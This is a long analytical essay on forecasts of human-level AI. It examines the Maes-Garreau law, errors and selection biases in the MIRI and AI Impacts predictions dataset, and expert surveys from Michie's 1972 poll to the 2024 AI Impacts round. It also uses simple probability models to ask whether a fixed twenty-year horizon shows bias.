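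AI Impacts later cleaned the collection, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a correlation of -0.017 between a forecaster's age and his horizon. A correlation of -1 would mean that horizons fall in a perfectly straight line as age rises, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation is negative, as the law requires, but so small that older forecasters expected AI only very slightly sooner than younger ones.

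How much this rules out depends on how scattered the forecasts are. If the forecasters' ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, and they all followed the law but typically missed their expected year of death by 20 years, the correlation should be about -0.5. With 65 forecasts, a measured value near zero is compatible with a true value between about -0.26 and 0.23, so the data would comfortably rule out a law of that strength.

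Extreme forecasts weaken the test, however, and the cleaned collection contains some. AI Impacts calls its average dates "fairly meaningless" because a few outliers pull them so far, and the mean predicted year, 2067, is three decades later than the median. If one of the 65 forecasts had a horizon of a thousand years, the correlation that the law should produce would shrink from -0.5 to about -0.1, which the data could not distinguish from zero. That figure would mostly reflect the age of the person who made the thousand-year forecast. A rank correlation would be a better measure because it depends only on the order of the horizons.

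AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* allows that another factor could also hide a real effect. The collection mixes forecasts from different decades, and AI Impacts found that the six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic. Minsky was 33 and Good was in his forties when they made their first forecasts. If the early forecasters were younger than the later ones, their optimism would make youth look like a cause of short horizons, which could cancel out a real tendency for older people to expect AI sooner.

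Counting the forecasts that fall near the forecaster's year of death avoids the outlier problem, because a horizon of a thousand years is just one more miss. Twelve of the 55 forecasts fall near that year, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 34 per cent. That range is low enough to reject the idea that most forecasters date AI to the end of their lives, but some may do so, and even a fifth of forecasters doing so would be hard to detect in a collection of this size.

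Studying the effect of age on forecasts requires comparing people of different ages who make forecasts at about the same time. Following one person over time doesn't isolate that effect. Kurzweil has given 2045 since he was 57, so his horizon has shrunk by a year for each year of his age, as the strong reading of the law requires, but the same is true of anybody who keeps to a date, including someone who has good evidence for it. Surveys are better suited to this comparison than a collection of published predictions, because many people of different ages answer the same question in the same year.

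### What the result implies about wishful thinking

The usual explanation of the Maes–Garreau law is that people would like to believe they will escape death. AI Impacts argues that, if so, the effect should be strongest for technologies that could save a person's life fairly directly. Uploading and the Singularity could do that, but human-level AI seemingly could not. The law may therefore hold for predictions of uploading, as Maes reported, even though it probably fails for predictions of human-level AI.

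This is a reasonable way to reconcile Maes's chart with the later data, but not everyone would accept the distinction between the technologies. Maes's colleagues thought that a superhuman AI would provide uploading almost at once. A forecaster who agrees, and who thinks human-level AI will soon lead to superhuman AI, expects human-level AI close to the date on which he expects to be saved. The MIRI collection presumably includes some people who think this way and many who don't. A fair test of AI Impacts' argument would look at the believers separately. Futurists are the obvious group to examine, but AI Impacts counted only six of them among the forecasts made since 2000.

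AI Impacts also treats the missing effect as evidence that wishful thinking is not a strong influence on AI predictions in general. That would be a reason to trust them more, since a forecaster's hopes have nothing to do with when AI will appear. But this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument about uploading. The lack of an age effect is evidence against wishful thinking only to the extent that forecasters expected human-level AI to save them from death. If they did not expect this, fear of death gave them no reason to wish for AI early. If they did, AI Impacts loses its reason for expecting the law to fail.

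A researcher may want his field to matter, or want to be there when the problem is solved. The first wish could shorten the forecasts of a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old by the same amount, in which case comparing forecasts by age would not reveal it.

Kelly also offered an explanation that does not involve wishful thinking. He argued that technology changes so fast that people can no longer picture the world after their own deaths, so they place whatever they can picture before that point. He called death a "personal mini-singularity". If this is right, the law should hold for human-level AI as much as for uploading, because people's inability to imagine the distant future does not depend on whether a machine could save them. AI Impacts' defence therefore does not apply to this explanation, and the weak correlation counts more heavily against it than against the explanation based on fear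 of death.

AI Impacts suggests also testing for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society expect it sooner. This would detect hopes unrelated to age, but the result would be hard to interpret. Someone who thinks AI is a fairly simple engineering problem might reasonably expect it both to arrive soon and to go well. And if frightened people also tend to expect AI soon, because fear makes the danger feel close, they would offset the hopeful people, and the correlation would be near zero even though emotion had shortened both groups' forecasts.

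## The case that the pattern comes from whose predictions were collected

The evidence for a twenty-year horizon, and most of the evidence against the Maes-Garreau law, comes from one collection of forecasts that MIRI commissioned. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Luke Muehlhauser each re-examined its entries. Grace found that a misread spreadsheet had produced one of the best-known results drawn from the collection, and Muehlhauser found that three small groups of people had made most of its forecasts.

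### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made much the same forecasts, and concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on the date of human-level AI. To make that comparison, they needed to record who was an expert, but the spreadsheet they released has no column for it.

The dataset has eight columns recording how each forecaster arrived at a date. They include causal models, philosophical arguments, "non-expert authority" and "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" covers experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An expert who built a model would get a different label. Grace concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had read the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. Exactly 62 forecasts have that label, the same as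 the number of experts in the paper, and the remaining 33 match the number of non-experts. Sotala suggested the same explanation, and he and Armstrong accept that the finding rests on an error.

The paper therefore compared two very mixed groups. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and two others appear in both, because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others. Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI, were among the non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Grace still thought the label had some connection to expertise. Only about ten of the 95 entries looked obviously wrong to her, though thirty were doubtful for other reasons. But with this much mixing, the similarity between the groups is very weak evidence about experts.

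The paper found, by accident, that forecasts based on expert authority look much like the others. This did not surprise Grace, because whether people mention their reasons seems fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

Ten years after the correction, a report for the research organisation RAND still repeats the finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

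### Four groups instead of two

AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters, by what they seemed to work on, into AGI researchers (those working specifically on artificial general intelligence), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else. Armstrong used these groups to produce replacement figures, which Grace published with her correction.

| Group | Forecasts | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median predicted date, forecasts since 2000 |
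|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 22 | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 15 | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 8 | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 58 | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong gave only percentages, so the numbers of forecasts in the table are the counts that match them. The median dates come from AI Impacts.

The groups no longer look alike once they are sorted by what people do. AGI researchers and futurists put 14 of their 28 forecasts in the band, and everyone else put 7 of 30 there. If the two groups had the same forecasting habits, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eighteen, so it is suggestive rather than firm. But it somewhat weakens the original argument, which was that experts and amateurs must be guessing in the same way because their answers matched.

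The forecasts for all groups are less clustered than in the 2012 result. The share in the band is 36 per cent in both, but the 2012 band was ten years wide, from 16 to 25 years, while this one is about fifteen years wide.

### What the cleaning changed

Armstrong's new figures use AI Impacts' edited version of the collection. AI Impacts removed the results of several large surveys from the original 95 entries, along with duplicates from different sources and repeat predictions one person had made less than ten years apart. It also removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI and some that the searchers appeared to have gathered in a biased way. It added a few forecasts the searchers had missed, leaving 65 entries.

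The cleaning hardly changed the typical date. The median of Armstrong's single-year estimates stayed at 2030, and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

AI Impacts also replaced the single-year estimates with up to two years for each forecast. The first is the earliest year by which the forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not. The second is the latest year at which the forecaster implied that it was still less likely than not. A forecast that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both. A forecast that says only that AI will not be here by 2080 gets 2080 for the second and nothing for the first.

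This avoids a problem with Armstrong's midpoint rule, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. But the new coding assigns the year 3000 to someone who says that AI will obviously exist before then, however soon they really expect it. The earliest likely years are therefore upper limits on the forecasters' real even-odds dates.

On this coding, the median forecast in the cleaned collection has a horizon of 30 years, which is longer than the famous horizon of about twenty. This shows that the pattern depends partly on how someone converts a written prediction into a number of years. It doesn't prove that people typically expected AI in thirty years, because the coded years are upper limits.

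AI Impacts also found errors in what the searchers had counted as predictions. Kurzweil had bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection included Kurzweil's side as a forecast and left out Kapor's. It also contained several forecasts of seventy years, which came from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within seventy years, much later, or never. The searchers had recorded only the people who chose "within seventy years". If the question had said forty years, the collection would have shown a cluster at forty. AI Impacts says it has corrected this problem at least in part.

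### Three groups of people

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a fairly close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed the singularity and using technology to enhance human beings. Alexander Kruel, who shared those interests, gathered 23 more in interviews in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser says these three groups account for about 70 per cent of the forecasts. He gives the number of others as 29, which would make 75 in total, but this is probably a slip for 19, since 46 of 65 is 71 per cent.

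Gaps in the collection matter most for claims about what people have "always" predicted. It has only three forecasts by individuals from between 1971 and 1992, two decades in the middle of the field's history. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other, all by estimating when computers would match the power of the human brain.

The collection omits at least one forecast from that period. In 1977 a journalist quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, as saying that AI would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint rule would turn this into a horizon of about 250 years, far outside the band. That would misrepresent McCarthy, who seems to have meant that nobody knew. But he was a prominent expert who declined to say "twenty years", and the collection has almost no forecasts from that time.

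Another problem is that the futurists were in touch with each other. Muehlhauser found that even those who stayed off the mailing lists regularly spoke or wrote to several people who were on them. Their eighteen forecasts may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

Kruel's interviewees were more varied. They included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. All had answered more or less the same questions at about the same time, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the series as a survey. About a third of the collection therefore consists of opinions from a single period, the year or so before Armstrong and Sotala published their analysis.

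Muehlhauser thinks these groups are prominent partly because of who did the searching. The searchers were contractors working with MIRI, which had created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been an active member of Extropy Chat. Searchers with friends in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. Without searching thoroughly, Muehlhauser came across several qualifying forecasts that were not in the collection. He thinks all this is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the distribution, which seems right. But we don't know what a better search would have found, and the missing forecasts might have clustered in the same place.

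### Who publishes a date

Even a perfect search could find only published predictions. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to think that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish theirs. Someone who expects it in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about its consequences than someone who expects it in a century, and a publisher has more reason to print the book. People also tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, which should favour surprisingly long forecasts as well as surprisingly short ones.

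Short forecasts can be overrepresented even if nobody is trying to be interesting. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they are describing. The other five will leave it out. Someone who searches all ten books will find five forecasts, with a median in the 2020s, although the median of the ten writers' opinions is 2050.

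Something like this probably happened in the 1960s. Muehlhauser reports that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss how soon human-level machines would come. He thinks most of the early scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but less motivated to write their views down. Claude Shannon, for example, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came up at all. He gave no year, so a graph of predicted dates would leave out his opinion but could include Good's guess of 1978, published in 1962. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, also gave no date. At a panel discussion in 1961, when Minsky offered optimistic bets about what computers would do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

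People who think human-level AI is achievable soon are also more likely to go into AI research, especially AGI research. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that researchers' forecasts will therefore tend to be early for reasons unrelated to what they know. Of the 41 statements made since 2000, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers. The AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than that of the other AI researchers, and the median for the six people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists was later still.

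These gaps could exist because the AGI researchers were biased or because they knew more. A researcher who has spent ten years on general intelligence might be optimistic because he was optimistic when he started, or because of what he has learned since. Either explanation would account for the gap in the table. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, roughly two decades, as an upper limit on the bias. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to ask people for their predictions before they entered the field and again later.

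### Statements compared with surveys

Surveys should be less affected by some of these effects. People don't need a striking opinion to fill in a questionnaire, and they usually answer anonymously. AI Impacts therefore compared the median predicted date in seven surveys with the median in public statements by similar people. In three cases the survey date was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was 2 years earlier, and in the remaining three it fell within the range of the comparable statements. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade, and describes the comparison as rough and non-rigorous.

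The evidence for a full decade is thinner than that summary suggests. Two of the seven comparisons use Kruel's interviews, which AI Impacts also counted among the public statements, so it was partly comparing the interviews with themselves, which would tend to hide any difference. The 23-year gap is also doubtful. It is the difference between a survey median of 2085 and a statement median of 2062 for people who are neither AI researchers nor futurists, but another table on the same page gives the median for that group as 2101, based on six people. If 2101 is right, the survey date was 16 years earlier than the statements, and the largest piece of evidence for the effect becomes evidence against it.

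The coding introduces an error in the opposite direction, because the statement dates are upper limits, while the survey dates are often the year by which a person thinks human-level AI is as likely as not. If the statement dates are too late, the true gap is larger than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala also found that surveys gave later dates, but they compared a single survey published in 1973 with statements made mostly in recent decades, so their comparison can't separate the effect of surveying people from the effect of the period.

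Published forecasts, then, probably predict human-level AI earlier than the groups they come from would, and a decade is a reasonable guess at the difference. If AI researchers as a whole thought it was thirty or thirty-five years away, the ones who published might well say twenty or twenty-five, even if no one favored those numbers. But the selection of forecasts for publication can't be very strict, since more than a fifth of the forecasts in the cleaned collection are over 75 years ahead.

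### How much clustering is there?

Armstrong did not run a formal statistical test on the collection because, as he explained in 2012, with so little data and so many possible biases, a test would give only a "spurious feeling of certainty". No test can correct for a biased sample, but a rough calculation can still show how much clustering there is to explain. The answer depends heavily on what one would expect to see without any special preference for twenty years.

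The simplest comparison is with an even spread over 75 years, which would put about 13 per cent of forecasts at 16 to 25 years. The original collection had 36 per cent in that range, which by this comparison looks like overwhelming evidence of a preference for it.

But we shouldn't expect forecasts to be evenly spread. A horizon can't be shorter than zero but can be hundreds of years long, so forecasts will naturally cluster at the shorter end and thin out at longer horizons. A log-normal curve has this shape, so it is a more sensible comparison. The table uses log-normal curves with a median of 25 or 30 years, made wide enough to match the share of forecasts that were more than 75 years ahead (13 per cent in the original collection and 22 per cent in the cleaned one).

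| | Original collection, 16 to 25 years | Cleaned collection, 10 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 75 years | 13% | 20% |
| Smooth curve, median 25 years | 20% | 24% |
| Smooth curve, median 30 years | 21% | 26% |
| Actual forecasts | 36% (34 of 95) | 36% (21 of 58) |

In the original collection, the smooth curves predict about 20 forecasts in the band, but there were 34. If all 95 forecasts were independent, chance would produce an excess that large less than once in a thousand tries. But they were not independent, because the collection includes some people several times and some forecasts twice. Armstrong's midpoint rule and his choice of the band after seeing the data may also have inflated the excess.

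Most of the excess disappears in the cleaned collection, which doesn't have the duplicates or the midpoint rule. With a median of 30 years, the median AI Impacts found, the smooth curve predicts 15 forecasts at 10 to 25 years, and there were 21. Chance would produce 21 about one time in twenty, or closer to one time in fifty with a median of 25 years. This evidence might justify collecting more data, but it is far from showing that forecasters are drawn to a particular number.

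Armstrong replied to the correction that every group except "others" still had a clear tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead more often than at other dates, within the limits of the data. He is right that the band is a common choice, but a smooth curve of this shape always peaks at a horizon shorter than its median, so some band of short-to-middling horizons will be the most common even if no forecaster prefers it. A share well above the curve would show a preference, and only some of the groups have one. The AGI researchers and futurists put half their forecasts in the band. The remaining 30 forecasters put 23 per cent there, slightly below the 26 per cent expected from the curve. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 41 per cent, so they may still have a modest preference for the band. But the visible excess comes entirely from the two groups that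 expected AI soonest, who supplied nearly half of the forecasts in the cleaned collection.

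## Whether the horizon has stayed fixed since 1972

AI Impacts has compared published predictions from different decades, which helps show whether the horizon has stayed fixed. It has also surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, so the same comparison is possible for people who never set out to publish a date.

### Published predictions, early and late

In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts correlated the year of each forecast in the cleaned MIRI dataset with its horizon. The correlation should be zero if everyone uses the same horizon and strongly negative if everyone keeps to the same date. It was 0.13, so later forecasters gave slightly longer horizons, if there was any trend at all. With roughly sixty forecasts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.1 to 0.4.

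A correlation near zero between a forecast's date and its horizon fits a fixed horizon, but AI Impacts puts little weight on it because most of the forecasts come from the last decade or two of the collection. Forecasts made so close together are a poor guide to how the horizon changed over fifty years. A few extreme forecasts can also distort this correlation, as they can the one between horizon and the forecaster's age.

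AI Impacts also split the forecasts at the year 2000 and found that the two groups were similar. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differs between the groups by at most about 15 percentage points, a difference that AI Impacts thinks is fairly likely to arise by chance.

This test could miss a large change in the horizon. About 24 of the 65 forecasts date from before 2000, and with groups of that size the gap would have to reach roughly 35 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the median horizon had halved, from thirty years in forecasts made before 2000 to fifteen in later ones, forecasts as scattered as these would produce a gap of only about 23 points.

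The forecasts from before 1980 do look different. There are only six, and all have horizons below the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so one time in 64. But this assumes the forecasts were independent, and the early forecasters knew each other's views. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within a lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

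Other material that Muehlhauser collected from the period also points to short horizons. According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited the estimate of a study group on Air Force research that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider was less sure. He divided the twenty years into five for developing a partnership between people and computers and fifteen for using it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

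If the published horizon changed at all, it probably got longer after the 1960s. In that case, the predicted date would have receded slightly faster than the one year per year that Bostrom describes.

AI Impacts also disputes what Armstrong and Sotala inferred from the fifteen failed forecasts, which had horizons similar to those of the whole collection. If that similarity is real, it is evidence that recent forecasters behaved differently from earlier ones.

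Forecasts with short horizons fail first, so the failed forecasts in a collection tend to have shorter horizons than the collection as a whole. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people made forecasts, one for ten years ahead, one for twenty and one for thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine dates have passed. Three of those six forecasts had a horizon of ten years, two had twenty and one had thirty, while the full nine divide evenly between the three horizons. For the whole collection to show the same mix as the failures, new forecasters in 2010 would have to add something like six forecasts of ten years, three of twenty and none of thirty. They would have to favor short horizons much more than earlier forecasters did.

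The distortion matters in the MIRI dataset because the typical horizon and the typical gap between forecasts are both around twenty years. It would be small if forecasters had written at intervals much longer than their horizons.

The match between the failed forecasts and the whole collection is therefore weak evidence that horizons got shorter, since it rests on fifteen forecasts, while the six early forecasts are weak evidence that they got longer. Comparing early and late forecasts directly is the better method, and apart from the optimism of the 1960s, it shows no change distinguishable from chance.

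### The 1972 poll

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered (63, by AI Impacts' count), 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident they were.

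Nearly three-quarters of these scientists expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years. The median is uncertain because Michie apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty. AI Impacts puts it at fifty years. If the real expectations of those who chose fifty were spread evenly between twenty and fifty years, the median would be about 42. It would fall inside the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year band only if almost three-quarters of that group actually expected 25 years or less, which seems unlikely.

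The original MIRI dataset counted Michie's poll as one prediction, and the cleaned version leaves it out. Either choice is defensible, but as a result, graphs of the collection barely reflect the best evidence about what researchers thought in the early 1970s. The poll covers about ten times as many people as the six published forecasts from before 1980.

Michie's poll does not show what the same scientists would have said in 1960. He conducted it near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of AI hype, from 1956 to 1973. In 1966 an advisory committee had reported that machine translation of general scientific text was not in prospect, and the American government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Some of the scientists may have been much more hopeful before that. But by 1972 a twenty-year forecast was a minority view, even though Good and Minsky had made their forecasts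 only recently.

Muehlhauser knows of no survey of experts on this question between 1972 and 2005. He read several histories of the field and got the impression that few researchers discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules in one narrow area. One of them configured customers' computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Its commercial success gave people little reason to forecast a machine with general intelligence.

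The joke that human-level AI is "always" twenty years away implies that researchers in 1978 or 1985 were also saying "twenty years", but most of them seem to have given no date.

When surveys resumed, their medians were commonly twenty to forty years. AI Impacts compared Michie's survey with ten made since 2005, and his median of fifty years was the third longest of the eleven. Because the other medians vary so much, the safest conclusion is that researchers in 1972 were no more optimistic than those surveyed a generation later.

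### AI researchers since 2016

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to a proper test of the fixed horizon, because similar people answered nearly the same questions in different years. Researchers estimated the chance of reaching "high-level machine intelligence" by various years. The term means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is a harder target than adult human-level intelligence.

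The survey rounds of 2016 and 2022 are the easiest to compare. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were identical, and both rounds surveyed people who had recently published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), also by AI Impacts, kept the questions nearly unchanged but surveyed people from more conferences. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the medians from all four rounds in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

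Another team surveyed researchers in 2019 and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The table includes their figure for the researchers they contacted for the first time. The last column shows what the median year would have been if the horizon had stayed at its 2016 length.

| Survey | Median year | Horizon | Median year with a fixed 45-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
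| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2060 | 41 years | 2064 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2068 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2069 |

The horizon fell by 27 years over eight years. It would have fallen by only eight if the predicted date had stayed the same. For the first six years the median predicted year hardly moved, so the horizon shrank by a little more than a year each year. The median then moved twelve years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024.

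The 2016 and 2022 medians depend slightly on who does the analysis. Zhang and colleagues give 2058 for the 2016 survey where Portfolio gives 2061, and Sarma and colleagues describe the change from 2022 to 2023 as thirteen years, which implies 2060 for 2022. The medians probably differ because each researcher surveyed supplies only three points, such as a 10 per cent chance by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. These differences of one to three years are too small to account for a fall of twelve years.

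A change in who answered could account for more of the shift. AI Impacts notes that about 700 people from two conferences took part in 2022, and 2,778 from six venues in 2023. If researchers from the added venues expected AI sooner, the median would have moved closer even if nobody had changed their mind. But the 2024 round also drew on six venues, and the median moved closer again, by five years, so the wider sample can't easily explain the whole trend.

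The 2024 sample also has problems. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the sample came from. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of those companies expect human-level systems within one to four years. If their researchers agree, including more of them would have made the horizon even shorter.

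Asking the same people twice is the best way to exclude changes in the sample. Zhang and colleagues did this with some of the researchers who had answered in 2016, and found the opposite of the later trend. The group's median year was 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019, so their horizon grew from 46 years to 57. A fixed horizon would have moved the date by only three years, to 2065.

This is hard to interpret. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the questions, so the two answers are not strictly comparable. However, the researchers first contacted in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2016 result. For new wording to explain the difference, it would have had to affect the repeat respondents much more than the new ones. The people who agreed to answer a second time may also have been unusual. At the least, this shows that a field's median forecast can stay stable while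 its members' forecasts change a lot.

Question wording also changes survey answers. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation rather than every task, the median year was 2098 instead of 2042. The median for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in 2023, which gives horizons of 142, 93 and 74 years over the three rounds. The horizons for tasks and occupations both roughly halved between 2022 and 2024, but only the one for tasks came close to twenty years.

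The latest two medians for tasks, 24 and 18 years ahead, fall within the band. They don't confirm the old joke, though, because researchers gave much longer horizons in the three earlier surveys in the table.

Respondents to Michie's 1972 poll gave a median horizon of roughly 42 to 50 years, and the 2016 median was 45. The predicted date therefore moved from between 2014 and 2022 to 2061, which is close to one year later for every year that passed. This is the strongest survey evidence for a receding date, but the horizon was more than forty years, not twenty. The two surveys also asked different questions, and many of the surveys in between gave shorter horizons.

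### Forecasts that people revise as they go

Surveys come years apart, and forecasts can change a lot between them, but volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus can change their answers at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizons on its questions about "weak" and "strong" artificial general intelligence have fallen from fifty years to five, even where a machine would also have to pass a robotics test.

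A community forecast that fell from fifty years to five must have passed through the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year band. Sarma and colleagues don't say when the forecast was fifty years or how long it spent in between, though, so their figures can't show whether it paused at twenty. Language models also wrote the first draft of their report, with human researchers checking the facts, so the figures are best treated as round numbers that show a large fall.

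Predicted dates can also move later, even after several years of moving earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that individual forecasters sometimes postpone theirs. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had come to expect some of that scenario's milestones later than originally described. The group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, which the group defines as a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it.

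The group changed its forecast again after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect such a system in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower target than human-level AI, and the forecast may well be wrong. But the group moved its date in response to a single new estimate, so it is not simply saying "twenty years" out of habit.

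### What is left of "persistent"

There is very little support for the claim that AI researchers in general keep putting human-level AI about twenty years away. Their horizon was probably above forty years in 1972, was 45 in 2016, and reached the band only in 2023. The claim fits published predictions better. Horizons of ten to thirty years were common in the 1960s and again from the 1990s to 2012, the two periods from which the MIRI dataset has more than a handful of forecasts. The earlier forecasts were somewhat more optimistic than the later ones. What people published between those periods is mostly unknown.

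The published forecasts in the MIRI dataset also stop at about the time the modern surveys begin. The median horizon among researchers surveyed in 2016 was fifteen years longer than the median in the cleaned collection. Joining the two into one series would wrongly make the whole difference look like a change of opinion, when at least some of it arises because people who publish a date differ from the researchers surveyed.

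One or two more AI Impacts surveys could show whether researchers' horizon is still falling or has settled at eighteen years, provided that the questions stay the same and the mix of respondents changes little from year to year. If the median year stays at 2042, the horizon will drop below fifteen years in 2028 and leave the band. If the horizon has settled, a survey at the end of 2028 should give a median of 2046.

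## Whether a fixed horizon shows bias

A careful person who knew almost nothing about AI could have given nearly the same horizon for decades. So if forecasters in 1965, 1985 and 2005 had all said "twenty years", that alone wouldn't show that they weren't paying attention. Whether keeping the same horizon would have been reasonable depends on what the person assumed at the start, and on how much they should have revised those assumptions as the years passed without human-level AI.

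### Three forecasters with no news

Imagine three forecasters who follow the rules of probability and learn only one thing each year, that human-level AI has not arrived.

Anna thinks that each year, if human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, it has a 3.5 per cent chance of arriving. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. The chance of still having no AI after twenty years is then 49 per cent, so her median wait is about twenty years. After she has waited fifty years, it is still about twenty years, because the time already spent waiting doesn't change the yearly chance. Radioactive atoms behave like this, and a physicist who gives an atom the same half-life every year isn't biased.

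In 1960, Beth guesses that human-level AI is twenty years away, but she is very uncertain. Her beliefs follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the number of years instead of adding to it. The median is 20 years and the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 1, so she sees roughly a two-thirds chance that AI will take between 7 and 54 years. When 1980 comes without AI, she rules out half of her original probability, and the median of what remains is 1999. In 1999 her median becomes 2023, and in 2023 it becomes 2053.

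Carl uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow. Carl treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After n years of failure, counted from the Dartmouth conference in 1956, the rule gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 1 + t) that the next t years will also fail. This equals one half when t is n + 1, so Carl's median wait is always one year longer than the time already spent.

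| Year | Anna: known hazard of 3.5% | Beth: wide lognormal from 1960 | Carl: Laplace's rule from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1980 | 20 years | 19 years | 25 years |
| 1999 | 20 years | 24 years | 44 years |
| 2023 | 20 years | 30 years | 68 years |

Beth's horizon stays between 17 and 25 years from 1960 until about 2004. Anyone who collected her statements from that period would probably cite her as an example of the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, although she made no mistake in her reasoning. By 2023 she has missed three dates in a row, but she gave each only even odds, and three such misses happen one time in eight.

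Carl's horizon reaches about twenty years in the 1970s and keeps growing. Real forecasters did not follow his rule. It would have given 17 years in 1972 and a longer horizon in 2016, but the median horizon in surveys of researchers was about the same in both years.

### What the wait should teach

Only Anna says "twenty years" forever, and her assumption is the hardest to defend. The physicist knows an atom's hazard rate from measurements of many similar atoms. Nobody has watched many civilisations invent AI, so Anna cannot know that the rate is 3.5 per cent a year.

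Uncertainty about the rate changes the answer. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) shows that it can arise even when the hazard rate never changes, if the observer doesn't know the rate. Suppose you think AI's chance of arriving each year is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Your median wait is about 17 years. If twenty years then pass without AI, you should be 87 per cent sure that the rate is the low one, and your median wait becomes about 55 years, even though AI has not become any harder to build.

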